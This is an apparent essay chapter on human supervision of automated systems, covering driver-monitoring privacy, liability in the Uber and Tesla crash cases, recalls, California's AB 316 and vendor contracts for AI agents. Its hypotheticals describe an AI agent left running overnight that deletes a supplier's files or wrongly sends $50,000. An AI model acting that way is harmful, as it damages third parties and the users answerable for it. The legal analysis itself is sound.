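People adapt to whatever their employer or car measures, as drivers did with steering-wheel weights. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had faked keyboard activity to appear to be working. OpenAI's former watch mode, which paused the agent when the user became inactive, was open to the same trick.

Some checks are harder to pass without doing the job. To reset Euro NCAP's count of short glances, a driver has to look at the road for two seconds, which is long enough to see something, whereas Ford's 0.2 seconds was not. To score well on seeded faults without flagging clean work, a supervisor has to find the faults. The supervisor could still get help from a colleague or another AI model, but the company may not mind if that help is also available on ordinary days.

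### Privacy

A camera that follows a driver's eyes also films a person in a private space. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared sensitive recordings from customers' cars among themselves. EU law requires distraction-warning systems to delete their data immediately after processing it and forbids giving it to third parties.

That protects drivers but also removes evidence. Without the saved picture from Philadelphia, the investigators would have had a record of five seconds of perfect attention and no reason to test the phone. A reasonable compromise is to keep data only from crashes and emergency stops. Ford's monitoring module already worked this way, saving a few seconds of gaze data and a single image. Ford's separate data-sharing programs collected much more. Drivers had to agree to these before using BlueCruise for the first time but could opt out later and keep the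 feature.

The case for filming people's eyes is weaker at work. An employee who supervises AI agents would be on camera for the whole shift and may find it hard to refuse. Seeded faults give the employer better information about whether the supervision works, and they require recording only how the person handled the task.

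## Who is held responsible when the supervisor fails to act?

When a supervisor misses a failure and somebody gets hurt, prosecutors can charge the supervisor, the victims can sue the maker or the employer, and a regulator can press the maker to change the product. All three have happened in the United States after crashes involving cars that a person was supposed to be supervising. For AI agents, there is some new law but hardly any case law.

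### The prosecution of Uber's test driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to make emergency stops, and relied on Vasquez to make them. Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

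An attentive driver could probably have prevented this. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view during those 5.6 seconds. Four days later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle and could see him or her from 637 feet away. At its speed before the crash, the car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover that distance.

Records from a streaming service showed that Vasquez's account had been playing a television show for the whole trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that Vasquez was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If the lawyers were right, Vasquez was distracted by work rather than by the show.

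Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

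Managers rarely checked the videos of drivers, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban in the 11 months to February 2018, so Uber knew that some of the drivers supervising its cars weren't watching the road. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. Uber had given Vasquez an award for good performance a few months before the crash.

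Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). The human factors website Visual Expert calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted that people are bad at this kind of monitoring and still made Vasquez's lapse the probable cause. That objection is good if Vasquez's mind wandered, but weaker if Vasquez chose to watch television.

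Only the employee got a criminal record. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, and when it resumed testing elsewhere, it put two people in each car again.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while the software kept steering. McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

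Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sent the main claims to a jury in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Much of the evidence in the order counts against McGee, who admitted knowing that spotting stop signs was the driver's job. Anyone watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that took 11 seconds to cover at that speed. The car displayed an alert 66 seconds before the crash that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it.

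The order also describes failures by Tesla and its car. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about any of them. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for motorways and similar roads, but the software let McGee use it on this road.

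In three months of ownership, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because the driver was inattentive. McGee often then pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. The last trip had already included one strikeout, and McGee was one warning short of another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted McGee's use of Autopilot.

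In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled a separate case with the victims, according to Fortune (2025), so the trial decided only what Tesla owed:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for both victims | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | **$242.6 million** |

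Tesla owed far more than its share of the fault would suggest because the award included punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company's conduct and deter others. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concluded that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries.

That strategy had worked in 2023, when another jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in California. Fortune (2023) reported that the company blamed "classic human error", while the victims' lawyer argued that the system had malfunctioned and steered the car off course. The victims in that case were in the car, and the driver had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and their side could argue that Tesla had sold a system that needed a supervisor without doing enough to make sure it had one, which didn't require proving that Autopilot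 had malfunctioned.

Causation is the weakest part of the victims' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone even without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to motorways would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Still, a driver who has to steer has an immediate reason to look up, and a lockout lasting weeks would have taken Autopilot away from McGee well before the 23rd strikeout.

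### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states have asked that court to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

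Business groups make the fullest argument for Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims had argued that the car should have had a camera to monitor the driver, a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. The brief replies that these features weren't standard in 2019, and that nobody would have expected them in a car without Autopilot. Tesla could therefore have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance, even though the brief says driver assistance could save thousands of lives a year.

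The brief is right that a maker pays for crashes its system contributes to and gets no credit from the courts for those it prevents. But General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways, so other makers could have included two of the three features, even if most cars lacked them. A car without Autopilot also needs a camera less, because its driver has to steer.

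The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida normally limits them to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom tripled the full $129 million, for a limit of $387 million. If the appeals court triples only Tesla's share, the limit falls to $127.7 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The brief also relies on a 2025 decision in *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. That court reasoned that the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse.

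### The Autopilot recall

Unlike a lawsuit, which can compensate the victims of one crash, a recall can change every car. In October 2023, after investigating for more than two years, NHTSA began meeting Tesla to discuss its concerns about Autopilot. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of just over two million cars. In its report to NHTSA, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

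NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive rules about where they could use it.

Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8 per cent) had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate does not measure whether drivers watch the road.

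In April 2024, soon after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it, as ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported. The agency knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in how soon the warnings began in updated and older cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

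The test is better evidence than the 20 crashes, because there is no mileage figure to compare the crashes with. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion since then.

Two other NHTSA investigations concern Tesla's FSD. The agency opened one in October 2024, after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened the other in October 2025, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. In the second, it will also examine what warning drivers got and whether they had time to respond, which should be known before anyone blames a driver for not stepping in.

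*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths listed in NHTSA filings. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, so we can't tell from these filings whether the software, the driver or another vehicle caused each crash.

### A driver who overrode the system

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

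In most of the failures described so far, someone should have acted and didn't. In this case, a human action was part of the cause. The action wasn't input as defined earlier, because the car didn't need it to continue, and there is no sign that the driver was correcting a software mistake. A supervisor who is able to override a system may do so even when the system is right.

The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of a Tesla crash in Texas, although The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* states that the agency blamed the driver and not the software. The driver told police about passing out while using Autopilot. Investigators found phone searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggest impatience with the system but can't show whether the driver was conscious that evening. If the driver had passed out, it would matter whether the car's camera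 detected this and why the car responded to the pedal.

The driver faces a manslaughter charge, according to Notebookcheck. The victim's family is suing both the driver and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

### What law exists for AI agents?

California has the most direct rule. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

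Suppose a company leaves an agent running overnight, and the agent deletes a supplier's files. If the supplier sues the company and the agent's developer in California, neither can defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. But the supplier still has to prove its case, for example by showing that the company or the developer was careless. The defendants can argue that they couldn't have foreseen the deletion or that somebody else was more at fault.

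AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the machine, a ban that the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted". The developer can still argue that the company should have been supervising it.

A contract can also bind someone who never looked at it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The drafters wrote this rule in 1999 with much simpler software in mind, but under it a user normally can't get out of a purchase just because an agent made it overnight.

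No court appears to have decided who pays when an AI agent causes a loss while the user who was supposed to supervise it wasn't watching. The closest decisions concern simpler software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misinformed about refunds by the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

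In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone, but its rulings suggest that a vendor can be sued directly when its customers delegate decisions to its software.

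### Can a vendor enforce a duty to watch?

*Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that suppliers' contracts typically provide agents "as is", exclude liability for losses such as lost profits and deleted data, and cap total liability at the fees the customer has paid. Many contracts also give the customer no right to see the agent's logs or suspend it in real time, so a company can be responsible for supervising an agent without having the means to do it.

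The caps can be very low. If a company pays $200 a month for an agent that wrongly sends $50,000 to a stranger, a cap of one year's fees would limit the company's claim against the vendor to $2,400. The company would bear the other $47,600 even if it could prove that the agent was at fault.

Such clauses bind only the parties to the contract. The supplier whose files the agent deleted never accepted the vendor's terms, so the vendor can't use them to defeat the supplier's claim. The vendor could still cite the terms as evidence that its customer had agreed to watch the agent and was therefore more to blame.

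Consumers have more protection than businesses. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. If a term's meaning is in doubt, courts must choose the reading that favours the consumer. A duty to provide "appropriate" oversight may be too vague to count against someone who checked an agent's work each morning. A clause would be more clearly unfair if it required users to monitor a service they had bought to run unattended overnight. American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, but unconscionability is usually harder to prove.

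Advertising law is a further limit, since a disclaimer doesn't necessarily make a misleading headline lawful. The California case against Tesla applied this principle to a car, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can apply it to software. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

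That case concerned what the software could do, not who had to watch it. A case against the vendor of an AI agent would also be harder than the one against Tesla, because "keeps working while you are away" can be true even if somebody has to check the results later. The claim is misleading if customers reasonably take it to mean nobody has to check, or if the terms require someone to follow the task while it runs. No court appears to have ruled on this, or on whether a vendor can enforce a clause requiring users to supervise an agent.

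### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that people tend to blame an automated system's failures on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

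One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes. Elish argues more broadly that control has spread across designers, managers and software, while people's ideas of responsibility still centre on one person at the controls.

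The Tempe case fits this argument well in that Uber chose to switch off emergency braking, remove the second employee and check the videos only rarely, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person in the seat. It fits less well in that Vasquez had a working brake pedal and enough time to use it. Elish's argument is more persuasive if it adds that people in this job lack control over their own attention for hours at a time.

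One argument for holding supervisors responsible is that they will be less careful otherwise. A supervisor who might go to prison has a good reason not to look at a phone while working. Pilots and surgeons also rely on automated equipment, and few people would want to excuse them from paying attention.

A penalty can only influence behaviour that people choose. A driver can decide not to stream a show or attach a weight to the steering wheel, but nobody decides to let their mind wander, or to expect that the car will brake as it did the last thousand times. The threat of a fine would hardly have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track, who already had a strong reason to brake. It therefore makes sense to punish deliberate neglect and to make the manufacturer or employer pay for the lapses that any large group of supervisors will have.

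Courts can hold a manufacturer responsible without excusing the supervisor. The *Benavides* jury assigned most of the fault to McGee and still held Tesla responsible for its share. A 2018 British law goes further in protecting victims. It requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a car that was lawfully driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault. The UK's newer immunity for the user-in-charge protects people from prosecution for driving that they had no duty to watch.

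The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the maker has to compensate the victim in full and can then try to recover part of the money from the other person. In a case like *Benavides*, the victims could claim all their compensation from Tesla if the car was defective. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

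### What each sanction encourages

The way a court divides a loss can determine whether a maker fixes a known weakness. Suppose that one car in 100,000 causes a crash like McGee's during its lifetime, with $129 million in losses. The average loss is then $1,290 per car. A better camera and longer lockouts would prevent half of these crashes, saving $645 per car, and would cost $300 per car. The fix is clearly worthwhile, but the maker gains from it only if it would otherwise have to pay enough of the losses:

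| Who pays | Maker's saving per car | Does the $300 fix pay for the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver pays everything | $0 | No |
| The maker pays 33% | $213 | No |
| The maker pays everything | $645 | Yes |
| The maker pays 33%, plus $200 million in punitive damages | $1,213 | Yes |

These figures are invented except for the sums from *Benavides*, but they show why a 33 per cent share may not be enough. They are also based on victims winning every time, whereas most cases against Tesla end in a dismissal or a settlement. With punitive damages of that size, the fix would pay for itself if the maker had to pay in about one crash in four. The reasonable part of the Chamber's warning is that a maker that had to pay in every case would have a reason to spend up to $1,213 per car to prevent $645 of harm, or to withdraw the feature.

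Sanctions also affect employers and supervisors:

| Sanction | Maker | Employer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting the supervisor | Keep a person in the seat who can take the blame | Little, unless prosecutors charge it too | Avoid deliberate distractions, or refuse the job |
| Damages divided by fault | Fix weaknesses that a jury would find obvious | Check that staff are watching, since it usually pays for their negligence | Take care, unless an insurer or employer will pay |
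| A recall | Satisfy the regulator at the lowest cost | Install the update | Little, especially if they can reverse it |
| Full liability for the maker | Prevent both the failures and the lapses | Little, unless the maker can recover money from it | Less care, unless other penalties remain |
| AB 316 | Test agents more thoroughly, and document what users agreed to watch | Limit what an agent may do unattended | Keep a record of what they checked |
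| A duty to watch in the terms | Write the duty as broadly as possible | Negotiate for logs and a stop button | Check what they can, and hope that nothing else goes wrong |

Damages can also discourage a maker from keeping records. Tesla's log of 23 strikeouts helped the victims argue that the company knew about McGee's habits and let them continue. A maker with no such log would have faced less evidence in court, but would also have known less about how drivers were using its cars. Regulators can prevent this by requiring makers to keep these records, as the NTSB has asked NHTSA to do since the BlueCruise crashes.
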